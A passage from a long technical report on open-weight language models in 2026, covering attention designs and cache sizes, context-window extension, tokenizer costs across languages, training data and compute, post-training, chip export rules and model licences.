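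$$21\times\frac{(512+128)\times2}{4}+20\times\frac{512\times2}{128}=6{,}880\ \text{bytes}\approx6.72\ \text{KiB}$$

per token, which is the figure in Raschka's gallery. The larger V4-Pro needs 9.62 KiB, or less than 10 GiB for a million tokens. Both keep a short window of recent tokens in their original form. For older text, only the merged entries remain, so details such as the exact digits of a number may be harder to recover.

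### Linear attention and the delta rule

Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size summary. It leaves out the exponential in the attention formula, so the output becomes a plain sum of values, each multiplied by the match between query and key. The query is the same in every term and can be moved outside the sum:

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s=S_t^\top q_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top$$

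The layer needs to keep only the matrix *S*, called the state. In the Kimi models, *S* has 128 × 128 numbers per head, however many tokens the layer has processed.

Plain addition has an obvious weakness. Suppose a text first puts a meeting at 5 o'clock and later moves it to 7. If both statements produce the key (1, 0) and the value is simply the hour, the state adds the two, and a query of (1, 0) returns 12. The delta rule corrects this by first looking up what the state returns for the key and then adding only the difference:

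$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$$

The model computes *β<sub>t</sub>*, the strength of the correction, from the current token. With *β<sub>t</sub>* = 1, the state returns 5, the layer adds 2, and the query now returns 7. This kind of layer is called DeltaNet.

DeltaNet removes an old entry only when something new arrives under a similar key, so outdated information can pile up. Gated DeltaNet therefore multiplies the whole state by a number *α<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 1 before each correction. If *α<sub>t</sub>* stays at 0.99, an entry keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. Everything in a head fades at the same rate, however. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each of the 128 rows of the state its own rate:

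$$S'=\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1},\qquad S_t=S'+\beta_t\,k_t\,(v_t-S'^\top k_t)^\top$$

A head can then keep one part of its state for thousands of tokens while it clears another. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares these designs with Mamba-2, which Nvidia uses in Nemotron 3. Mamba-2 has one fading rate per head, like Gated DeltaNet, but adds new information without the correction. With a rate of 0.9, it would combine the two meeting times into 0.9 × 5 + 7 = 11.5.

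Current models combine these layers with others whose cache grows with the length of the text. Qwen3.5, for example, has one full attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). The cache sizes below are from Raschka's gallery.

| Model | Layers with a fixed-size state | Layers with a growing cache | Cache per token |
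|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 GQA | 64 KiB |
| Upstage's 250B model (July 2026) | 36 KDA | 12 GQA | 48 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 KDA | 24 sparse MLA | 33 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 MLA | 27 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 GQA | 12 KiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 KDA | 11 sparse MLA | 11.7 KiB |
| Ling 560B (October 2026) | 63 KDA | 9 MLA | 10.1 KiB |

### Why some full or sparse layers remain

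A fixed-size state can store only a limited number of facts without interference. Two facts don't interfere if their keys are perpendicular, but keys of 128 numbers allow only 128 mutually perpendicular directions. Suppose the state in the example stores another fact, with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10. The delta rule stores it correctly, but its key isn't perpendicular to the meeting's key, so the answer for the meeting shifts from 7 to about 10.5.

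*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) shows the effect in tests where a model must find a fact planted in a text. At 2,000 tokens, a model with ordinary attention found the fact every time in all four versions of one test. A KDA model scored between 81 and 100 at that length, and between 11 and 78 at 8,000 tokens. Capacity is only part of the explanation, because the KDA model was not making full use of its state. A modified version raised the lowest score on a harder 2,000-token test from 5 to 85.

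A single layer with direct access to every token can greatly improve exact retrieval. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a state of only 64 numbers on this task. The error rate was 99.4%, and it fell to zero when they added one global attention layer. They note that this layer also gave the model more memory, because it stores every token. Hybrid models limit this extra memory use to a few layers.

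Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, compared the attention designs of 11 leading open-weight models as of September 2026. The designs varied widely, but direct retrieval of individual tokens still played a role among the top models.

### The Kimi Linear experiment

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of a hybrid with full attention, testing the design that Moonshot later scaled up for K3. They trained several models, each with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same settings. One used MLA in every layer. Another had three Gated DeltaNet layers for each MLA layer, and Kimi Linear had three KDA layers for each MLA layer. They also trained a version of Kimi Linear with RoPE in its MLA layers, which otherwise have no position encoding.

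| Model | MMLU-Pro | RULER | MRCR | Average of eight long-text scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA in every layer | 47.2 | 81.3 | 22.6 | 52.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 47.9 | 80.5 | 23.9 | 51.2 |
| KDA hybrid with RoPE | not given | 78.8 | 22.0 | 51.8 |
| Kimi Linear | 51.0 | 84.3 | 29.6 | 54.5 |

The long-text scores are for 128,000 tokens. RULER consists of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts, and MRCR requires retrieving one of several nearly identical passages from a long conversation. Kimi Linear had the best average, although it was slightly behind full attention on three of the eight scores. Its cache was up to 75% smaller, and with a million tokens it generated text up to six times as fast and read the prompt 2.9 times as fast. Reading speed differed little at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

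The version of Kimi Linear with RoPE scored slightly below full attention on long texts. Kimi Linear led on those texts only when its global layers had no position encoding, so KDA alone doesn't explain the lead. On the short-text test, the KDA hybrid scored well above both other designs.

A smaller trial with 16 layers tested the ratio, using perplexity on unfamiliar text as the measure. Lower is better:

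| KDA layers per MLA layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Using one KDA layer per MLA layer worked about as well as using three, but it doubles the number of MLA layers and therefore the cache. Using seven KDA layers per MLA layer still worked better than full attention, which may explain why the Ling model in the earlier table could use that ratio.

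This is good evidence that a hybrid can match full attention at this scale, since the models compared had the same size, data and training. But they had only 3 billion active parameters, and Moonshot has not published a full-attention version of K3 for comparison. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, had found that a hybrid's weaknesses appeared only in larger models.

### MiniMax's two changes of direction

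MiniMax used linear attention early, in MiniMax-Text-01, which combined a linear form called Lightning Attention with some full attention layers. The company returned to full attention with GQA for M2, in October 2025, and kept it in M2.5. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Haohai Sun, gives the M2 training team's reasons for the change.

The main one was quality. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on standard tests such as MMLU and LongBench, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax developed a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close. Sun did not know whether the measure would still predict real performance in an even bigger model, or what other weaknesses the tests had missed.

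The team also tried sliding windows. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* reports that the windowed version scored 72 on a RULER task with 128,000 tokens, compared with 90 for full attention. Sun describes attempts to convert a model that had already been trained with full attention. He suspects that retrieval heads form early in training and hardly adapt afterwards. If so, the result is stronger evidence against converting a trained model than against designs such as Gemma's, which use windows from the start of training.

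Sun's other objection concerned software. Agents repeatedly send the same long opening, such as a code repository, and a server saves a lot of work by reusing the cache for the shared part. This is simple with ordinary attention because every token has its own cache entry. A linear attention layer has only one state, and the server needs the state from exactly the point where two texts diverge. vLLM (2026) calls this the hardest part of supporting Kimi K3, and Moonshot contributed code to solve it. The solution takes extra memory because, SemiAnalysis reports, vLLM saves K3's states every 32,000 tokens and at the ends of prompts. At 0.4 GiB each, the copies saved every 32,000 tokens would alone add about 13 GiB to the 27 GiB K3 already uses for a million tokens.

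In June 2026, MiniMax changed course again and gave M3 sparse attention. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents now need to process hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens at once, which makes full attention require too much computation. They chose sparse attention partly because it still uses the standard attention calculation, so existing software and hardware need fewer changes. It also keeps an entry for every token, which avoids the problem with shared openings.

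The indexer selects blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens, because GPUs handle blocks more efficiently. Each block gets the score of its best-matching token. Each group of query heads has its own selection of 16 blocks (2,048 tokens), which always includes the block containing the current token. Picking the top blocks gives the indexer no useful training signal, so it is trained separately to match how the main attention distributes its weights over the selected tokens.

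Lai and colleagues tested the method against GQA in a model with 109 billion parameters, trained from scratch on three trillion tokens. The method performed about as well as GQA on their benchmarks, although they acknowledge a remaining gap in retrieval from long texts. With a million tokens, attention took 28.4 times less computation per token, and the model read prompts 14.2 times as fast and wrote 7.6 times as fast. By their formula, the indexer's search accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining attention computation at that length.

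M3 used full attention in its first 3 layers and sparse attention in the other 57. Its October successor uses sparse attention in all 60. Both need 120 KiB of cache per token, because the method doesn't discard anything. This is more than most hybrids need, but it keeps every token directly accessible in every layer. The choice fits MiniMax's earlier worry about reasoning, but the company hasn't published a comparison between M3's design and a current hybrid such as KDA.

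### From 2,048 tokens to a million

BLOOM, LLaMA and ChatGLM-6B were trained on about 2,000 tokens at a time, roughly three pages of English. ChatGLM2 extended this to 32,000 in mid-2023, and one version of GLM-4 reached a million. In Raschka's gallery, most of the largest models of 2026 accept 1,048,576 tokens, and many smaller ones accept 262,144.

A smaller cache makes such lengths practical, but the model must also handle distances between tokens that did not occur in training. With RoPE, the problem lies in the pairs of numbers that rotate slowly. LLaMA's slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn, so within 2,048 tokens it turns by only 14 degrees. In a text eight times as long it would reach 108 degrees, which is outside the range the model was trained on.

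The simplest remedy divides every position by eight, which brings all angles back into the familiar range. But neighbouring words then differ by only an eighth of the usual angle, and the model has trouble telling their order. YaRN, a widely used method from 2023, treats the pairs differently according to their speed. To extend the window by a factor *s*, it replaces each rotation speed *θ<sub>i</sub>* with

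$$\theta_i'=\gamma_i\,\theta_i+(1-\gamma_i)\,\frac{\theta_i}{s}$$

For fast pairs, which have made many full turns within the training length, *γ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 and the rotation speed stays the same. For pairs that have not completed a single turn, it is 0 and the rotation slows down by the full factor. Pairs in between slow down by an intermediate amount. YaRN also makes the attention weights slightly sharper, since they are spread over more tokens. The developer then usually trains the model briefly on long texts. Qwen3.8-27B handles 262,144 tokens without YaRN and a million with it.

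Kimi K3 has no rotations to adjust. Moonshot AI lengthened the model's training texts in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million, according to study notes on its technical report. Other developers stop at shorter lengths. Baidu pre-trained the base model of ERNIE 5.5 Flash on up to 128,000 tokens, although the model accepts a million.

The advertised window is only the length of text a model accepts. Tan and colleagues note that a longer text contains more passages that resemble the right one, which can make recall worse. Scores also depend heavily on the test. At 128,000 tokens, Kimi Linear scored 84.3 on RULER but only 29.6 on MRCR, where the wrong passages look almost like the right one. The flagships of 2026 are far larger and have had much more training, so their scores should be higher, but in any model, a good result on finding planted facts is weak evidence of success on harder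 searches.

There is also less evidence about accuracy on longer texts. Moonshot and MiniMax report accuracy at 128,000 tokens, an eighth of the window that K3 and M3 offer, while their figures for a million tokens measure speed and memory. Domyn trained its Edge model on texts of up to a million tokens but recommends using no more than 262,144.

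## Tokenizers, training data and training compute

A context window of a million tokens holds several times as much English as Amharic or Khmer, because most tokenizers split text in those languages into many more tokens. Developers determine how text is split when they choose the vocabulary, before training starts. They also decide which texts to train on and for how long.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

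BLOOM, LLaMA and GLM-4 all use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. Suppose the sample contains "lake" five times, "lay" four times and "take" three times:

1. "l" and "a" occur together nine times, more than any other pair, so "la" becomes a token.
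2. "k" and "e" now lead with eight, so "ke" becomes a token.
3. "la" and "ke" occur together five times, so "lake" becomes a token.

Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. To split new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order. It splits "flake" into two tokens, "f" and "lake", but "take" into three.

Any string that is frequent in the tokenizer's training sample gets its own token, whether or not that token is useful. Le Scao and colleagues found entire web addresses in early versions of BLOOM's vocabulary, because some documents repeated them many times. They removed duplicate lines from the sample and retrained the tokenizer.

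BLOOM's tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging bytes, starting with all 256 possible values, so it can represent any text. LLaMA's tokenizer splits characters that aren't in its vocabulary into bytes. A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so a missing one usually becomes three tokens.

LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, ChatGLM-6B's about 130,000, BLOOM's about 251,000 and Gemma 4's about 262,000. A larger vocabulary encodes the same text in fewer tokens but needs more parameters. With a vocabulary the size of BLOOM's, the smallest LLaMA would grow from 6.7 to about 8.5 billion parameters, because the model stores two matrices with one row per vocabulary entry. Developers can extend an existing vocabulary. For GLM-4, Zeng and colleagues learned Chinese and multilingual tokens separately and merged them with an OpenAI vocabulary, for a total of 150,000 entries.

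### What other languages pay

The usual measure of a tokenizer's efficiency is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Dividing a language's fertility by that of English gives its premium:

$$F=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{words}},\qquad P=\frac{F_{\text{language}}}{F_{\text{English}}}$$

BigScience wanted BLOOM's fertility in each language to be no more than about 10% worse than that of a tokenizer made for that language alone. It tried 150,000 and 250,000 entries and needed the larger size to get there:

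| | English | Spanish | French | Hindi | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language tokenizer | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
| BLOOM | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.58 |

Arabic missed the target, but even there BLOOM uses only 17% more tokens per word than in English.

Many later tokenizers do much worse outside their main languages. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, shows how six of them split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", written here in Latin letters:

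| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | vid-povi-dal-nist | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 128,000 | vid-povid-al-nist | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 200,000 | vid-pov-i-dal-nist | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | vid-pov-id-al-nist | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,000 | v-id-pov-i-da-l-ni-st | 8 |
| Qwen3 | 151,000 | v-i-d-pov-i-d-aln-i-st | 9 |

Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have vocabularies of the same size, but DeepSeek's tokenizer needs twice as many tokens for this word. Ovcharov attributes this to developers training mainly on English and Chinese, which leaves few vocabulary entries for Ukrainian. Across a set of news texts, Qwen3's tokenizer used 3.6 tokens per Ukrainian word, while all six tokenizers used about 1.2 per English word.

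The gaps are larger for other scripts. According to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali has a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with the Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenizers. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that Khmer needs about 13 times as many tokens as English with Mistral's and Nvidia's tokenizers, whereas no script tested needs more than 3.4 times as many with Google's.

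Running an open model takes more time and memory in languages that need more tokens for the same content. At a premium of 4.5, a context window of 262,144 tokens holds about as much Bengali text as 58,000 tokens would hold in English. The KV cache for the same content is 4.5 times as large, and the model needs 4.5 times as many steps to generate it.

These figures assume that both languages use about the same number of words, which isn't always true. Zulu uses one word where English uses several, so its tokens per word overstate the extra tokens needed per sentence. The script itself clearly matters, though. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that, with GPT-5's tokenizer, the highest premium among 20 African languages was 8.9, for texts in N'Ko, a West African alphabet. Of the 11 tokenizers in the main test, which included BLOOM's, Gemma 4's had the lowest average premium,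 at 2.38.

Higher fertility also predicted lower accuracy in research on 16 African languages cited in *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026). The tokenizer may not be the cause, because a language with little training text tends to get both a poor vocabulary and a poorly trained model. The paper lists remedies that include a version of BPE that favours merges for badly compressed languages, and methods for fitting a new vocabulary to a trained model, which only users who have the weights can apply.

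### Three training corpora

Meta trained the two larger LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion tokens and the two smaller ones on a trillion. Touvron and colleagues give the sources and how often the larger models went through each one:

| Source | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive | 67% | 1.10 |
| C4, another filtered version of Common Crawl | 15% | 1.06 |
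| Code from GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia in 20 languages | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 1.06 |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 2% | 1.03 |

To choose web pages for LLaMA's training data, Meta trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages cited as references on Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded those it classified as random. The Wikipedia text in the training data covered 20 languages, all written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, so LLaMA's training included little Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.

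Touvron and colleagues stress that all of this was publicly available, unlike the data behind GPT-3, in the sense that anyone could download it. But the books came partly from Books3, a collection of mostly copyrighted works that circulated without their authors' permission. LLaMA's training data included only 177 GB of books and papers, while some competing models used up to 2 TB of books. Touvron and colleagues suggest this as a reason why LLaMA-65B fell slightly behind on MMLU, a broad exam.

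*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes ROOTS, the 1.6 TB text corpus that BigScience built in BLOOM's 59 languages. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of it, partly at events with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Any group of at least three people fluent in a language could add it if they committed to selecting sources and guiding the processing.

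The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made extract of Common Crawl. BigScience added OSCAR because its other sources fell about a third short of the text it needed, and because leaving out web data would have made BLOOM hard to compare with other models. Native speakers set the filters for each language. One filter removed pages with too few common words such as "the" or "of", a sign of spam written for search engines. Together, the filters discarded 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones.

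Even so, the languages have very unequal shares of ROOTS. English makes up 30%, simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. All the Niger-Congo languages together, including Swahili and Yoruba, have about 0.4 GB, and Bambara has less than 400 KB. BigScience sampled text for the tokenizer in the same proportions, so it has few merges for these languages. This may be why BLOOM's tokenizer was not the best in Somide's comparison.

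Meta kept only code from projects under permissive licences, while a bug left BigScience with only code under the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code.

GLM-130B was trained on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. In the GLM-130B paper, Zeng and colleagues name the Pile (1.2 TB of English), WudaoCorpora (1 TB of Chinese) and 250 GB of Chinese forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer pages that they collected themselves. Books3 is part of the Pile, so its books were probably in GLM-130B's training data. ChatGLM-6B was trained on about a trillion tokens in the same two languages.

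### More tokens, less documentation

The largest training token counts have risen roughly seventyfold since BLOOM, which was trained on 366 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for V3 in 2024, and Raschka's gallery lists 26.7 trillion for a German-English model from July 2026.

Descriptions of training data have often become vaguer. The GLM-130B team named its corpora and gave their sizes, but for GLM-4, Zeng and colleagues list only kinds of source, such as web pages, books and code, and write that they gave more weight to books and Wikipedia. Outsiders can't reconstruct the mixture from this description or check whether it includes particular works.

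Some developers still document their data. The German-English model comes with a full account of its data mixture, and the developers of OLMo 3 and Marin also publish the data itself. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* names the main public datasets, including Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, and gives the amounts of web text used at each stage, but the Korean web pages come from the company's own collection.

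According to the report, SK Telecom had 16.2 trillion tokens available but only enough computing power to train on about half. A small model, trained to reproduce a larger model's ratings, scored each document from 0 to 4 for educational value. For the later stages, the company raised the minimum score and also scored documents for difficulty, so that the hardest material came last. Of 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text, it used 3.68 trillion in the first stage and 0.22 trillion in the second.

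BigScience defined quality as text "written by humans for humans" and deliberately left judgements about content to the people choosing sources. A.X K2's training data includes text written by other models. Some developers now remove hazardous material from their training data as a safeguard.

A.X K2 beat its predecessor by more than 30 percentage points on some tests, despite training on about 15% fewer tokens. Better data selection probably helped, but the company also changed the architecture and post-training. The small ChatGLM models allow a slightly clearer comparison because their size stayed at about six billion parameters. The first version scored 25.2% on MMLU, about what guessing gives on four-option questions. The second scored 45.2% after training on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to its model page, *ChatGLM2-6B*. A 40% increase in tokens seems too small to explain that jump,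 and Zeng and colleagues also credit better data, though they say they still haven't found a general principle for choosing it.

### How much computation training takes

A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

*N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the layers to find out how to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as much work, because each matrix needs two calculations, one for its own adjustment and one for the signal it passes to the layer below. For LLaMA-65B,

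$$6\times65.2\times10^{9}\times1.4\times10^{12}\approx5.5\times10^{23}$$

The rule leaves out the comparisons between queries and keys, which add about 2% at LLaMA's training length of 2,048 tokens and much more on long texts. Many training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Counting this recalculation raises the 6 to about 8. GLM-130B's developers report that their GPUs ran at 43.3% of full speed including the recalculation and 32.5% excluding it.

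The table applies the rule to models old and new. For mixture-of-experts models it uses active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 | 0.37 | 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| GLM-130B | 130 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
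| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 150 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K2 | 33 | 8.2 | 250 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| German-English model (2026) | 3.2 | 26.7 | 8,300 | 5.1 × 10²³ |

The last model took about as much computation as LLaMA-65B, but with a twentieth of the active parameters and 19 times the text.

BLOOM, GLM-130B and LLaMA-65B each took about a million GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips. Meta trained LLaMA-65B on 2,048 chips for about 21 days, Zhipu and Tsinghua trained GLM-130B on 768 for two months, and BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 for three and a half months. SK Telecom planned to train A.X K2 on 512 newer B200 chips for 70 days, or 860,000 GPU-hours, which would have involved three times as many operations as training LLaMA-65B.

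Le Scao and colleagues estimate that BLOOM's final training run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and that trial runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest.

### Why LLaMA's small models had so much training

DeepMind's 2022 research suggests training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter for a fixed compute budget. Substituting *D* = 20*N* into *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives *C* ≈ 120*N*². At this ratio, the best choice for BLOOM's budget would have been a model with about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. BLOOM has about three times as many parameters and was trained on about a third as many tokens. The DeepMind result came out while BLOOM was training. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens, but it had to repeat text because ROOTS contained only about 341 billion tokens.

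LLaMA-65B is close to the 20-to-1 ratio. LLaMA-7B is far beyond it, because Meta also wanted to reduce the cost of running the model. Processing a token takes about 2*N* operations, so a model that handles *T* tokens during its use costs

$$C_{\text{total}}\approx 6ND+2NT$$

The compute used to train LLaMA-7B could have trained an 18-billion-parameter model on 370 billion tokens. By DeepMind's rule, the larger model would have been somewhat better, but it would have needed 2.7 times as much compute for every token it processed. After a trillion tokens of use, LLaMA-7B would have saved more than half the compute used to train it. Meta's approach also depends on small models continuing to learn, and Touvron and colleagues found that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion training tokens.

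The comparison with GPT-3 supported this approach. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both have scores, with less than a thirteenth of its parameters. The margin was only 0.3 points on HellaSwag (79.2% to 78.9%) but 17.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1% to 60.5%). GPT-3 led by about one point on the other two tests. GPT-3's scores came from OpenAI's own paper, so differences in testing may account for the narrowest gaps. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which by the 6*ND* rule took four times as much computation as training LLaMA-13B.

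Developers have since raised the ratio of training tokens to parameters much further. SK Telecom writes that it prioritised fast operation over strictly compute-optimal training. However, the 20-to-1 ratio comes from dense models and doesn't apply directly to mixture-of-experts models, which can also store knowledge in experts that a given token doesn't use. Counting all parameters, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per parameter and A.X K2 on only 12.

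### The developer's own post-training

For BLOOMZ, BigScience built xP3, a collection of 83 existing datasets covering 46 languages and 16 kinds of task. Volunteers had written templates that turn each dataset entry into a request and its answer. For example, a template might follow a film review labelled "positive" with a question about whether the reviewer liked the film and the answer "yes". T0, an earlier English-only model trained this way, had beaten models ten times its size, and BigScience wanted the same effect in BLOOM's languages. Most of the requests were in English even when the data was not, so the team also made a version with machine-translated requests to test whether the language of the requests mattered.

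Zeng and colleagues on the ChatGLM team found that real human requests and conversations were vital to a chat model's quality, and that templates or model-written responses were no substitute. The team wrote most of the first models' example conversations themselves, and later combined their own material with data they bought. The two projects' different aims explain some of the disagreement. Templates suit a model that has to classify a review or translate a sentence, but they contain little of what people say to a chatbot.

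Human feedback probably played only a small part in ChatGLM-6B's training. Zhipu AI's model page lists supervised fine-tuning, "feedback bootstrap" and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the 2024 report describes the post-training as mostly supervised fine-tuning.

Post-training has become much longer since then. A.X K2's used roughly 300 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion for BLOOMZ, which is not far short of the total for BLOOM's entire pre-training. SK Telecom paired responses containing long reasoning with short, direct ones, so that users can switch between the two modes, and then used several stages of reinforcement learning. It had already mixed example requests and responses into the later part of pre-training, so pre-training and post-training are no longer clearly separate.

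Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, shows how much a developer can now improve a model without a new pre-training run. The model attempts a task such as repairing a program, tests or graders score the result, and training then makes successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt needs a safe environment and reliable scoring, and Moonshot AI had to rebuild much of its software to provide these on a large scale. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%).

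Reinforcement learning takes more computation per training token than the 6*ND* rule implies, because the model must first generate the text it learns from. Generation adds about 2*N* operations per token, and more if the developer discards some of the attempts.

### Access to chips

A new US rule may make it harder for Chinese developers to get this much computing power. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have required a US licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been renting such chips abroad instead of importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its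 major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Whether it does depends on how many licences the US government grants.

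## Licences and what they permit

A model licence is a legal document in which a developer permits others to use a model, usually with conditions. Some licences are a few paragraphs long and allow almost anything. Others have revenue thresholds, lists of forbidden uses or excluded countries. The strictest early licences prohibited commercial use. Most new restrictions in 2026 target companies that sell access to models they did not train.

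### What a licence has to settle

A licence first has to define what it covers. The MIT licence was written for software and covers "software and associated documentation files". Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), the licence for Kimi K2, uses the same phrase, so readers must assume that weights count as software. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) explicitly lists the weights, parameters, configuration files, code and documentation. Developers can also license code and weights separately. Zhipu AI published the code of ChatGLM-6B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but restricted the weights, so a company could reuse the code but not the model.

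Licences also differ in how they restrict the use of a model's output, which developers often use to train smaller models. Llama 2's licence banned using its output to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this, but the new model's name had to begin with "Llama". The K3 licence has no such rule. However, anyone using a model through a hosting company must also follow that company's terms. Databricks forbids its customers to use the output of its hosted Kimi models to build anything that competes with them.

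If a user breaches a Llama licence, Meta can terminate it, and the user must then delete the model. The K3 licence has no termination clause. It grants permission only if the user meets its conditions, so a company that ignores one arguably never had permission for that use.

### Permissive licences

Under the MIT licence, a company can sell access to a model, modify it and release the result on its own terms, without paying or informing the developer. It only has to keep the copyright notice and the licence text with any copies. GLM-5 has an MIT licence, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and so does DeepSeek V4-Pro.

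Google uses Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, and Alibaba uses it for Qwen3.8-27B. It allows the same things as MIT but also includes patent terms, which MIT lacks. Each contributor grants users a licence to the patents needed to use the work, and a user who sues over patents in the work loses that patent licence. Anyone who passes on modified files must mark them as changed.

The Linux Foundation published OpenMDW in 2025 as a permissive licence written for models. It covers the architecture, the parameters and any data, documentation or software that the developer supplies with them. It grants permission under copyright, patents, trade secrets and database rights, which are a separate form of protection in the European Union. It places no conditions on the model's output. Like MIT and Apache 2.0, it doesn't require the developer to release anything more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)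 found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the OSI definition requires.

### BLOOM's list of barred uses

BigScience wrote a Responsible AI License (RAIL) for BLOOM that allows commercial use at no charge. The 13 uses it forbids include harming minors, spreading false information in order to hurt others, and impersonating people. They also include some that many users would consider legitimate, such as giving medical advice, interpreting medical results, and producing information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. Anyone who publishes text from BLOOM must make clear that a machine wrote it.

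BigScience's 13 bans on uses of BLOOM also apply to derivatives. Suppose a hospital supplier fine-tunes BLOOM to summarise appointment letters and sells the result. The supplier can choose its own terms for the new model, but they must include the 13 bans, and its customers must pass them on too. So the supplier can't allow a customer to use the model to interpret blood tests. A model trained on BLOOM's output to behave like BLOOM also counts as a derivative.

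BigScience reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it can't do this remotely because it has no access to copies on other people's computers.

### Research-only licences

Meta licensed the first LLaMA models for non-commercial research and reviewed access requests case by case. The first ChatGLM-6B licence also allowed only non-commercial research. It prohibited military use and any act that might undermine China's national security and unity, and it named a court in Beijing for disputes.

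Neither company kept these terms for long. Meta allowed most commercial use with Llama 2 in July 2023. Zhipu let companies use ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 commercially for free if they registered, according to *Open-Source Models No Longer Want Everyone to Use Them for Free* (Zhou, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Zhipu then switched its flagship models to the MIT licence with GLM-4.5.

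### Licences with size thresholds

The Llama 2 licence introduced a requirement that a company get Meta's permission if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model came out. Only a few of Meta's largest competitors were that big. The threshold applies only to that month, so a company that grows past 700 million later can keep using the same version. Smaller companies may use Llama freely, except for a list of prohibited uses.

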